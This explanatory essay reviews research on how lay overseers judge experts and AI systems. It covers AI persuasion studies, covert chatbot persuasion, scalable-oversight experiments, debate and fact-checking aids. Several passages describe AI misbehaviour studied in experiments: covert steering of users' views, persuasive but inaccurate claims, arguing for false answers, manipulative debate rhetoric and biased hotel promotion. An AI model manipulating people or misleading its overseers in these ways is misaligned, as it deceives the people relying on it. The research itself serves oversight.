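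Predictions about AI in general are harder to use, because many are vague or are about systems nobody uses any more. A good record can also come from luck. If 32 people each guess at five yes-or-no questions, on average one of them will get all five right, and that person is the most likely to be invited to brief a board. Goldman points out that guessing can't explain success at tasks with countless possible answers, such as landing a spacecraft on the moon.

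### When a second opinion counts

Agreement from other experts needs more care, because its value depends on how they came to agree. Suppose Frida would call a safe tool safe 80% of the time, and an unsafe one safe 20% of the time. She is then four times as likely to call a tool safe if it is safe than if it is unsafe. If the board started at even odds and she calls the tool safe, the board should now be 80% sure that it is.

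A consultant, Hanna, then says that she agrees with Frida. Goldman shows that the board should multiply Frida's ratio by a second one:

P(Hanna agrees, given that Frida is right) ÷ P(Hanna agrees, given that Frida is wrong)

If Hanna tested the tool separately and is as reliable as Frida, this ratio is also 4. The combined odds are 16 to 1, and the board should be 94% sure. If Hanna repeats whatever Frida says, the ratio is 1 and the board should stay at 80%. The same is true if Hanna agrees 40% of the time whether Frida is right or wrong. If Hanna runs no test of her own but reads Frida's evidence critically, and agrees 90% of the time when Frida is right and 60% when Frida is wrong, the ratio is 1.5 and the board should be 86% sure.

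Goldman concludes that a novice can't simply count experts. A small group whose members checked for themselves may deserve more weight than a large group that follows one leader. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts is not true in general and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement might add evidence. For example, if Hanna is good at choosing whom to follow and chose Frida over ten other scientists, her choice gives the board some evidence that Frida is reliable.

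The board can learn a good deal by asking Hanna what she checked herself. If she has read only the vendor's report, her view is not a second opinion on the tool. Shared training is harder to detect. Two researchers who learned the same methods and use the same test data may make the same mistake even if they have never met. Goldman thinks influence from a shared source is extremely common within a field.

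### Learning to talk like a physicist

An overseer might also hope to learn enough of the experts' language to question them. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this ability interactional expertise. Their paper *Expertise Revisited I* (2015) describes it as an understanding of a field gained by talking with its practitioners, without practising it. Managers of technical projects often have it, and so do some journalists.

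Collins developed the idea while studying physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. He could not do their calculations or build their equipment, but from the mid-1990s he went to almost all their conferences. He then tested himself with an imitation game (*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins 2016). One physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist answered them. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers and tried to identify his. Seven couldn't tell, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

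The test was easier than a free conversation. The rules excluded mathematics and personal questions, and the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. Even so, Collins needed nearly a decade among the physicists to pass it.

In 2015 he ran a more detailed version, with eight new questions and marks out of 32.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 specialists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists |
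|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| 3 astronomers from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The astronomers did little better than the social scientists, although they had heard talks on the subject for years. Qualifications can therefore mislead. A professor of computer science who has never worked on medical scans may know little more about Frida's tool than a well-read board member.

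In the last column, the markers who knew nothing of the field gave everyone about the same score. Collins takes this to show that all experts look alike to the public, though he had only two such markers. The two who knew his work put the groups in nearly the same order as the specialists did, even though people with their background scored only 17 when they answered the questions themselves. If that result held up with more markers, a board that can't judge briefers itself might get useful help from someone with modest knowledge of the field.

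Collins also found that his own expertise had gone out of date. He marked the physicists down on one question, about why a detector should go underground, because he was sure they were wrong. His answer had been correct ten years earlier, but he had missed the change since then. An overseer who relies on last year's briefing about AI could make the same mistake much sooner.

After days of teaching, people can feel they have this expertise when they don't. Collins and Evans reprint an argument between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that the noise in a 40-metre prototype was already low enough, so the large detectors needed only their extra length to reach the target. Collins asks readers to stop here and work out how he replied. He tells them that if they can't, they know less than he does, however well they feel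 they have followed. He had asked whether the prototype used "power recycling", an arrangement that the large detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that a new arrangement could introduce new noise, though he considered this a technical problem and not a fundamental one.

A trainer could turn this into a quick exercise by playing a recorded exchange between two experts, stopping it before a good question, and asking everyone to write down what they would ask. Board members who had accepted Frida's claim that the tool worked in three hospitals would find out whether they thought to ask if those hospitals used the same scanners as theirs.

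### When the briefer is an AI

Many people now ask a chatbot to explain things, so the briefer they must judge is often an AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell listeners whether their partner was a person or an AI. They compared each group with people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

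| Persuader | Shift towards the persuader's side |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, listeners could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI increased donations by more than three times as much as canvassers from a fundraising firm did.

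The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to about the debaters' pace, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

Listeners could hardly tell whether those claims were true. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was also linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. A board member could therefore leave an AI briefing misinformed but feeling that she had learned a lot.

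This also weakens the first of Goldman's five kinds of evidence. He suggested that a novice can learn something from seeing which side answers every objection. An AI that answers any objection fluently within a second will usually look like the more knowledgeable side, whether or not its answers are right.

Persuasion is not always harmful. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among listeners whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later.

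### Eight weeks or one conversation

An AI could also influence an overseer without her knowing it was trying to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly changed one group's chatbot so that, for the next eight weeks, it argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Everyone else kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

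The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even after adjusting for the people it never reached, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068, so rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect. A passing remark may also persuade less than a sustained discussion.

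The result is less reassuring for an overseer than it looks. A briefing resembles the open conversation, since she sits down with the AI to discuss one subject at length. The covert case is closer to a vendor's assistant at work that slips in a favourable remark about the vendor's product. That product would come up at work far more often than basic income does in ordinary life. But in the experiment, people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded than others, so frequent remarks may have little cumulative effect.

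People with the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it. But they trusted it about as much as the others trusted theirs, and used it just as often.

### Does the AI move people where deliberation would?

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose deliberative polls as the standard for telling good AI influence on people's opinions from bad. They argue that a chatbot's influence is more likely to be legitimate if it shifts opinions in the same direction as such a poll, which gives people a weekend of balanced material, discussion and questions to experts.

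One study used 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy and how chatbots should behave. Each of 4,088 people talked to one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed one of the poll topics, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest discussed travel. Across the proposals, discussing the poll topics tended to move opinion in the same direction as the polls had, while discussing travel did not.

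The one clear difference was that the average gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the polls, but had not narrowed after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may tell users what they want to hear more than a political opponent would, but they didn't test this.

The main objection to the benchmark is that agreeing with a poll doesn't make a view correct. A poll's briefing material may leave out something important, as the Cambridge hearings on DNA research perhaps did with bioterrorism. A chatbot that mentioned the missing danger might move people away from the poll's result, and would then score worse for being more informative. Hewitt and colleagues accept that an AI could sometimes do better than a poll. In a blog post about the project, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale,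 de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt add that a model could also move people in the right direction with faulty arguments. They treat a low score as a reason to investigate and don't want developers to train models to score highly.

The six models also had very similar effects on people. The researchers find this encouraging, but Goldman's argument suggests a reason for caution. A board member who gets the same answer about a tool from three chatbots may feel that she has three independent opinions, but if the models learned from much the same text, they may share their mistakes. The benchmark can't distinguish shared mistakes from correct answers, because the models would agree in either case.

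### Protecting a briefing

If an audience can't reliably spot a bad briefer, the organiser can change the conditions of the briefing. The best-tested method is to limit the speed and length of an AI's responses, which reduced persuasion by 4.2 points in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But listeners also rated the AI's arguments as weaker and felt that they had learned less. The limit holds back true claims as well as false ones, so it protects people from undue persuasion but doesn't make them better informed.

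Inviting opposing briefers has less direct support. Goldman's argument gives a good reason for it, because a board can't see which objections Frida fails to answer unless someone raises them. The narrower party gap after deliberative polls fits the idea that hearing the other side matters. But the polls also differed from the chatbot conversations in length, material and company, and people can converge on a mistake. A debate between Frida and Georg can also make the question look evenly balanced even if 95 specialists in 100 would side with Georg, so the organiser should tell the board how opinion in the field divides and how independent those opinions are.

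Somebody therefore has to choose the briefers well. Goldman describes how American courts screen scientific witnesses before a jury hears them. From 1923 to 1993, the main test was whether specialists generally accepted the witness's method. In 1993 the Supreme Court recommended considering other factors too, including whether the work had been peer reviewed and published. Publication alone is a weak test, however. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper that claimed new evidence for gravitational waves. Collins writes that the paper looks to an outsider like a possible Nobel prize, but none of the physicists he asked had read it, because Weber had lost their trust. An organiser should therefore ask several specialists what they think of a briefer's work, as well as checking the briefer's publications.

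Organisers can also publish everything the briefers say and hand out, including the full record of any conversation with an AI. Listeners are bad at noticing false claims. Outsiders with more time or knowledge may catch them, but this helps a board only if someone reports the errors before it votes. Hackenburg and colleagues used software to pick out the factual claims in the conversations in their study and check them against the web, so large-scale checking is feasible. Velez and colleagues propose that independent auditors send chatbots the same questions over time and watch for changes in the answers, but they didn't test whether such audits work.

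That is one reason to leave time between the briefing and the decision. Another is that a persuasive speaker's effect is probably near its strongest if the board votes the same afternoon. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues shows that most of an AI's effect disappears within months, but not how much disappears in the first week or two, which is as long as most boards could wait.

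## How well do non-experts judge an AI that knows more than they do?

A rater who compares chatbot answers usually has only minutes, while a board can postpone its vote and ask around. The chatbot may also know far more about the subject than the rater does. Researchers on scalable oversight recreate her position by giving non-experts questions that experts can answer but non-experts mostly can't. They then use the experts' answers to check when the non-experts were right to trust the AI.

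The early results were encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model from before ChatGPT. They got more questions right than either the model alone or people working without it. Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts helped.

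### Answering what you know and copying the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts and found a less impressive explanation for part of this success. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They did best on questions where they sent none. These results give no sign that questioning the model exposed its errors, though they don't show that chatting did harm either, since people probably chat longer about questions they find hard. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the others.

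Suppose Ines faces 100 questions with two options each. She knows 40 of the answers and guesses the other 60, so alone she can expect to get 70 right. The model gets 75 right. If she answers her 40 and copies the model on the other 60, she can expect to get 85 right, more than either would get alone, without checking any of the model's answers. With a model that gets 98 right, the same strategy would bring her to about 99. If she knew none of the answers, she would do no better than the model alone.

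The strategy can't explain all of Bowman's results. In another test, people answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full, so they couldn't know the answers beforehand. People with the model still did better than people alone or the model alone, and the number of messages made no clear difference. People may have been able to check the model's claims against parts of the story, which is harder with questions about law or medicine.

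### A model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants would rarely be able to answer from memory. The questions had two options each and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was mostly but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, spending about seven minutes per question. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, gives the full results. Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by copying the answers the model gave when asked directly.

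By these figures, participants corrected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers but rejected roughly 100 of its 576 right ones. In 20 of the 72 corrected cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, or pieced the answer together from several replies.

Whether an overseer improves on the model depends on the balance between these two effects. If the model is right with probability *a*, and the overseer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its right answers, then

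change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *s*

Here *a* was 0.75, *c* was 0.375 and *s* was about 0.18, so accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points. With the same *c*, accuracy would have stayed level if participants had spoiled 12.5% of the right answers. Unnecessary corrections do more harm when the model is more accurate. If it were right 95% of the time, accuracy would stay level only if participants spoiled no more than 2% of the right answers.

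Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before they started chatting. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In an unplanned analysis, those who read the arguments were clearly better at spotting when the model was wrong, without clearly doing worse when it was right. But their Brier scores were worse, because the arguments made them less sure of the AI's answers, most of which were right.

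The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. That comes to about 16 hours per person. Half also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

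The freelancers with the list got 73% right and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than copying GPT-4. When an AI gets an answer wrong, it may also be wrong about which step needs checking. Experts who assessed the lists for the twelve questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought that only 39% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

The freelancers stated their confidence before they saw the AI's answer, after they read it, and after they researched it. On average, their confidence in the answer rose when they read it and again when they researched it, even if it was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. But many freelancers who found nothing against the AI's answer took that as proof that it was right. One found a legal question too difficult to research and wrote, "I had no choice but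 to lean towards the answer AI provided".

A wrong answer about surgery might contain five true statements about anatomy and one false statement about what the surgeon should do next. Someone who looks up the anatomy will be reassured. Suppose the statements she checks turn out to be true for 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. If she was 75% sure of the answer before checking, she should be only 77% sure afterward, because most wrong answers would have passed the same check.

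These experiments tested two simple methods, and Recchia and colleagues say we can learn little from their results about more elaborate ones. The experiments also used old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were current in 2023. GPT-6 Astra, which has a near-perfect score on GPQA, would probably get far more of these law and surgery questions right. To repeat the experiments with a model like that, researchers would need questions hard enough for it to get a quarter of them wrong, and lay people would have even less basis for judging its answers.

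### When two AIs argue

Debate is meant to make errors easier to find, because each AI has a reason to point out flaws in the other's case. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 507 people in total. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and nuclear fusion.

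Each judge first chose which of two statements they thought was true. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned them, and the false one was that it had funded early research and then lost interest. The judge then read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each arguing for one statement, and chose again. In the consultancy experiment, a single copy argued for the statement it was given, whether true or false, and the judge could ask it questions.

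| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 judges | 16 judges |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 judges | 18 judges |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The judges in the consultancy experiment became much more confident but no more accurate. The AI argued for the wrong answer half the time, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't do, so the judges faced a harder test than most users do. But the result shows that being able to ask questions does little to protect a judge when the only answers come from the AI trying to persuade her.

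The gain from debate should be interpreted cautiously, because the researchers partly determined the judges' low starting point. Carro and colleagues wanted about half of the judges to start with a wrong belief about the wider topic, for example that nobody has managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft. When too many people held one view, the researchers dropped some of them at random. The judges who started with a wrong belief improved from 20% to 44% correct, and the others from 62% to 70%. Together, the judges had started below the 50% expected from random guessing, which left more room to rise than to fall. After the debate, they gave 53 right answers out of 92, which is compatible with a true rate of about 47% to 68%, so it isn't clear that debate made them more accurate than chance.

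The judges' changes of mind are better evidence that the debate helped. After it, 19 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only 4 switched from right to wrong. If they had picked answers at random after the debate, about 27 would have switched to the right answer and 19 to the wrong one.

Combining several judges' verdicts gave the best results. After the experiments, Carro and colleagues sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 62.5% of groups. When they gave more weight to confident judges, the figure was 65.3%, up from 45.8% before the debate. Weighting the votes improved the result by only two groups, so the vote itself probably matters more than the weights.

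In another of the experiments, discussion did not make judges more accurate. They read a debate and then talked it over in small online groups for up to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before talking and 62.2% afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 56 before the debate to 71 after the discussion. An organiser who wants a panel's verdict on a factual question might do better to collect everyone's vote before the members talk.

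Judges' confidence was still of some use. Among judges who had read a debate, 61% were right overall, but 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right. These confident judges made up just over a quarter of the group, which implies that about 56% of the others were right. An employer could therefore accept the most confident judges' verdicts and send the rest to an expert, as long as one mistake in four among the accepted verdicts is tolerable. However, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that when some speakers used manipulative rhetoric, judges' confidence did not indicate whether they were right.

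When Carro and colleagues put the same questions to AI models, Gemini 3 Flash answered 93% correctly without reading any debate, far more than the human judges did with one. An organisation that could trust such a model to answer honestly would not need human judges for these questions, but debate is intended for cases where the organisation can't trust the model to do so.

Stronger debaters could help or hurt a lay judge. In an experiment by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 29% of the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 test. In November 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Elasky and colleagues used AI judges and found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. A current model would easily be a better critic than a lay judge, but the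 judge might not be able to check its objections.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

Checking is easier if the overseer has the evidence in front of her. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Raters recruited online judged whether each sentence was accurate, as did an AI fact-checker that searched the web and picked out quotations. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, the average rater 75.1%, and the majority verdict of several raters 80.6%.

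People still did better than the AI on sentences where it was less confident. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. When the researchers let people decide those sentences and the AI decide the others, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when people could see the evidence the AI had found.

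This arrangement sends the difficult cases to the human, so she does not have to work out where the AI is likely to be wrong. It works only for errors that the AI is unsure about. The figures imply that the fact-checker was also wrong about roughly 125 of the other 1,638 sentences, which no human checked.

Jain and colleagues tried ten kinds of help. When raters saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they tended to follow it even when it was wrong. When they saw only search results and quotations, they did better if the AI was right and no worse if it was wrong. As raters gained practice, the search results and quotations gradually stopped helping, and the kinds of help that pushed raters towards a verdict made them less accurate. An employer who chooses a display for newly briefed staff may need to test it again once the staff have some experience.

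In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a document. Relevant passages or an AI-written explanation made them more efficient without reducing their overall accuracy. But people given the explanation accepted more of the AI's answers and missed more of its errors, while those given the passages accepted fewer answers and tended to reject some that were right. In the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as their most useful source of information, whether or not the AI's advice was correct. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people relied too much on ChatGPT's explanations. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, giving people explanations both for and against a claim reduced this overreliance but made them reject more good advice.

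The wording of an explanation also affects people's confidence in an answer. Steyvers and colleagues varied it in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), using answers from models such as GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, both long since replaced. People were less confident in an answer that came with "I am not sure" than in one that sounded certain, which is sensible if the AI uses such phrases accurately. They were more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

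People can also take on an AI's stated confidence. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 people in which those who saw an AI's answers together with its confidence became substantially more confident in their own answers. Similarly, practising with a cautious AI had made the novices who judged blood cells more cautious.

People can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people in an online fact-checking experiment gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The same person can trust AI too much on some questions and too little on others, like the participants who accepted most of GPT-3.5's wrong answers but rejected about 100 right ones. Telling an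 overseer to trust AI less would lead her to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones.

### Teachers and radiologists

Replacing lay overseers with experts should help on questions that non-experts can't understand, but experts make their own mistakes when they work with AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's reading of a scan as independent of their own, although both may depend on the same shadow.

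Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a task well within their competence. Each teacher saw a pupil's five answers to an exercise and a list showing which were right. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had graded the exercise 5 out of 10, and told others that an AI had. That grade was too harsh in one version, where four answers were right and the fair grade was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was right and the fair grade was 2. The teachers then gave their own grades.

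When the grade was too harsh, teachers missed the fair grade by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given it, and by 1.6 if they thought an AI had. After a statistical adjustment, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.3 points, a 22% larger error with the AI label. Without the adjustment, the error was 14% larger. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

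The teachers could have got this right by counting the correct answers, without knowing more about the subject. Like the fact-checkers, they had all the evidence on the page, but it came with a verdict. Even the teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade left nearly half of the three-point error in place on average.

On average, the teachers rated the AI well below a human colleague for ability, fairness and responsibility, which might have suggested that they would correct it more readily. But among teachers who saw the harsh grade, those who rated the AI as more able were more likely to leave the grade low. Megalokonomou's explanation is that people take strictness as a sign of competence. If that applies outside schools, a housing officer may be slower to question software that wrongly turns a family down than software that wrongly lets one through.

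The study has limits as a test of oversight. The grading was labelled as an AI's but involved no AI, although the researchers had checked that GPT-4o made similar errors. The exercise was also invented, so no pupil would suffer from a wrong grade, and teachers might look more closely at the work of a child they know.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the teachers who challenged the harsh AI grade least were younger, had postgraduate degrees and described themselves as confident with technology. An employer might well pick such people to oversee an AI system. Megalokonomou thinks training has to show them how and when their own judgment is likely to fail, not just tell them that AI can be wrong. She and her colleagues are developing a course for teachers that tries to do this.

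## Does teaching people about AI make them better at overseeing it?

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested a short lesson that showed people their own mistakes as well as an AI's. They recruited 249 people online to answer logic questions with four options each. Participants answered each question alone, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. They did this for one set of six questions and later for another, and after each set they estimated how many they had got right. The AI was right on four questions in each set.

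Everyone also answered four questions between the two sets. About half the participants, chosen at random, learned the correct answer to each question and, if they had got it wrong, read why the correct answer was better than theirs. The other participants got no feedback. The AI was wrong on two of the four questions, so the feedback also showed its mistakes.

### Better estimates, same reliance

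Of the people who had the lesson, 87 had misjudged their score on the first set. Their estimates were off by an average of 1.67 questions before the lesson and 1.14 after it. He et al. call the lesson highly effective at improving self-assessment, but this comparison overstates its effect. It leaves out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, and regression to the mean would have made some of the other estimates more accurate without any lesson.

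The same problem affects a more surprising result:

| Share of questions right | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Had overrated themselves (50 people) | 46% | 51% |
| Had underrated themselves (37 people) | 73% | 55% |

He and colleagues suggest that the lesson may have convinced people who underrated themselves that they were better than the AI, or that seeing the AI make mistakes made them less willing to take its advice. Either could be true, but many of these people had probably been lucky on the first set, so their scores would have tended to fall anyway.

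The random assignment allows a fairer test. On the second set, people who had taken the lesson did not differ significantly from those who hadn't, either in accuracy or in how well they chose between the AI's answer and their own. Their stated trust in the AI had also barely changed. The lesson was only four questions long, so a longer one might do more.

The first set also shows that an overconfident overseer can fail by trusting an AI too little. People who overrated themselves switched to the AI's answer in 32% of their disagreements with it, compared with 53% for people who judged their scores accurately. The overconfident people got 45% of the questions right, but would have got 67% by copying the AI.

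He et al. conclude that overrating oneself leads to relying too little on the AI. But relying too little on the AI could also make people appear to overrate themselves. Suppose two people both expect to get four questions right. One takes the AI's advice and gets four, while the other ignores it and gets two. The second person counts as having overrated herself only because she ignored the AI.

### Playing a language model

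Another approach is to teach people how AI works. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people spend about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. Participants guessed the next word in a text, then imitated example answers, then picked the better of two acceptable answers to earn a reward. A comparison group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

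All 274 participants then filled in a questionnaire on AI literacy and talked to a chatbot that tried to influence them. In one version it asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, in another it asked for money without a specific cause, and in the third it helped them book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "Featured".

The role-play group's self-rated AI literacy was 55.2 out of 70, and the video group's was 51.4. But a short introduction can make people think they have learned more than they have. The effect on persuasion is more interesting because it concerns what people chose to do. The odds of giving in were 42% lower in the role-play group. If half of the video group had given in, about 37% of the role-play group would have. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a reduction in the odds of anywhere from 4% to 65%. Participants also knew they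 would not lose any real money.

People who rated their AI literacy higher were no better at resisting, so the lesson seems to have worked in some other way. It included material on persuasion, such as an exercise in producing persuasive messages about losing weight. Someone who has just practised a persuasion technique may recognise it when a chatbot uses it, even if she doesn't understand how the chatbot learned it.

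The lesson appeared to reduce persuasion by the charity's chatbot as well as by the one with no cause. Fan and colleagues still see signs of discernment, because the role-play group rated the hotel assistant more truthful than the video group did. That is an odd sign of discernment, since the assistant was steering people towards particular hotels and its most common technique, by the researchers' classification, was biased information.

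None of the three conversations required people to find an error, which is the main limit for an overseer. Someone could become harder to persuade and still be unable to tell whether a summary of a medical letter is correct.

### One sentence of warning

Warning people that an AI makes mistakes takes even less time. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants decided whether each patient was ill by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a picture of tissue. An AI advised them on the first 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, all with the same 60–40 split between the colours. Participants then judged 25 more pictures without the AI.

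In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of picture the AI got wrong.

| | With the AI | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
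| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: neither | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| Experiment 3: warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: warning, but never any AI | 4% | 6% |

The warnings helped in the first two experiments. Vicente and Matute recommend telling users how often an AI is wrong, not just how often it is right, but the case for that wording is weak because the groups that read "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ significantly.

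The people who read neither figure gave the best estimate of how often the AI was wrong, putting it at 22% when the true rate was 17%. But they still copied the AI's mistakes, and they made the most errors.

In the third experiment, the warning made no clear difference while the AI was giving advice. People who worked alone got only 4% of these pictures wrong, but the AI led the others to get about a third wrong. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped once the AI was gone, because only the unwarned group then did significantly worse than people who had never used it. That evidence is indirect, and the difference between the warned group's 15% error rate and the unwarned group's 24% was not significant.

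In the first experiment, telling people about the AI's errors did not make them noticeably worse on the pictures it got right. This is probably because participants who doubted the AI could easily check its answer by looking again to see which colour was more common. A lay reader who doubts a legal answer can reread it and still not know whether it is right.

### Less reliance or better reliance

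Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used harder questions. They asked 400 people to solve two logic problems from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. After answering alone, participants saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that it was right about half the time on the logic problems.

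One group saw the AI's advice unaltered. A second also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. A third saw the words the model was least sure of highlighted in red, and a fourth saw the model's reasoning without its final answer. These aids are not lessons, but the experiment is still relevant because it measured separately how people responded to good and bad advice. The table covers the logic problems on which participants initially disagreed with the AI.

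| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | No final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the advice when it was right | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Rejected it when it was wrong | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
| Ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

The ratio shows how many times more often people took right advice than wrong advice. At a ratio of 1, they cannot tell the two apart. Highlighting and leaving out the final answer both reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to take less of the good advice. Only the disclaimer clearly improved the ratio. That may have been luck, because it was the only significant result among the dozen comparisons of this ratio that Bo and colleagues made across the two tasks. None of the aids clearly improved people's final answers.

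The same trade-off appeared in the jar task. When the AI gave its reasoning without a final answer, the share of people who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%.

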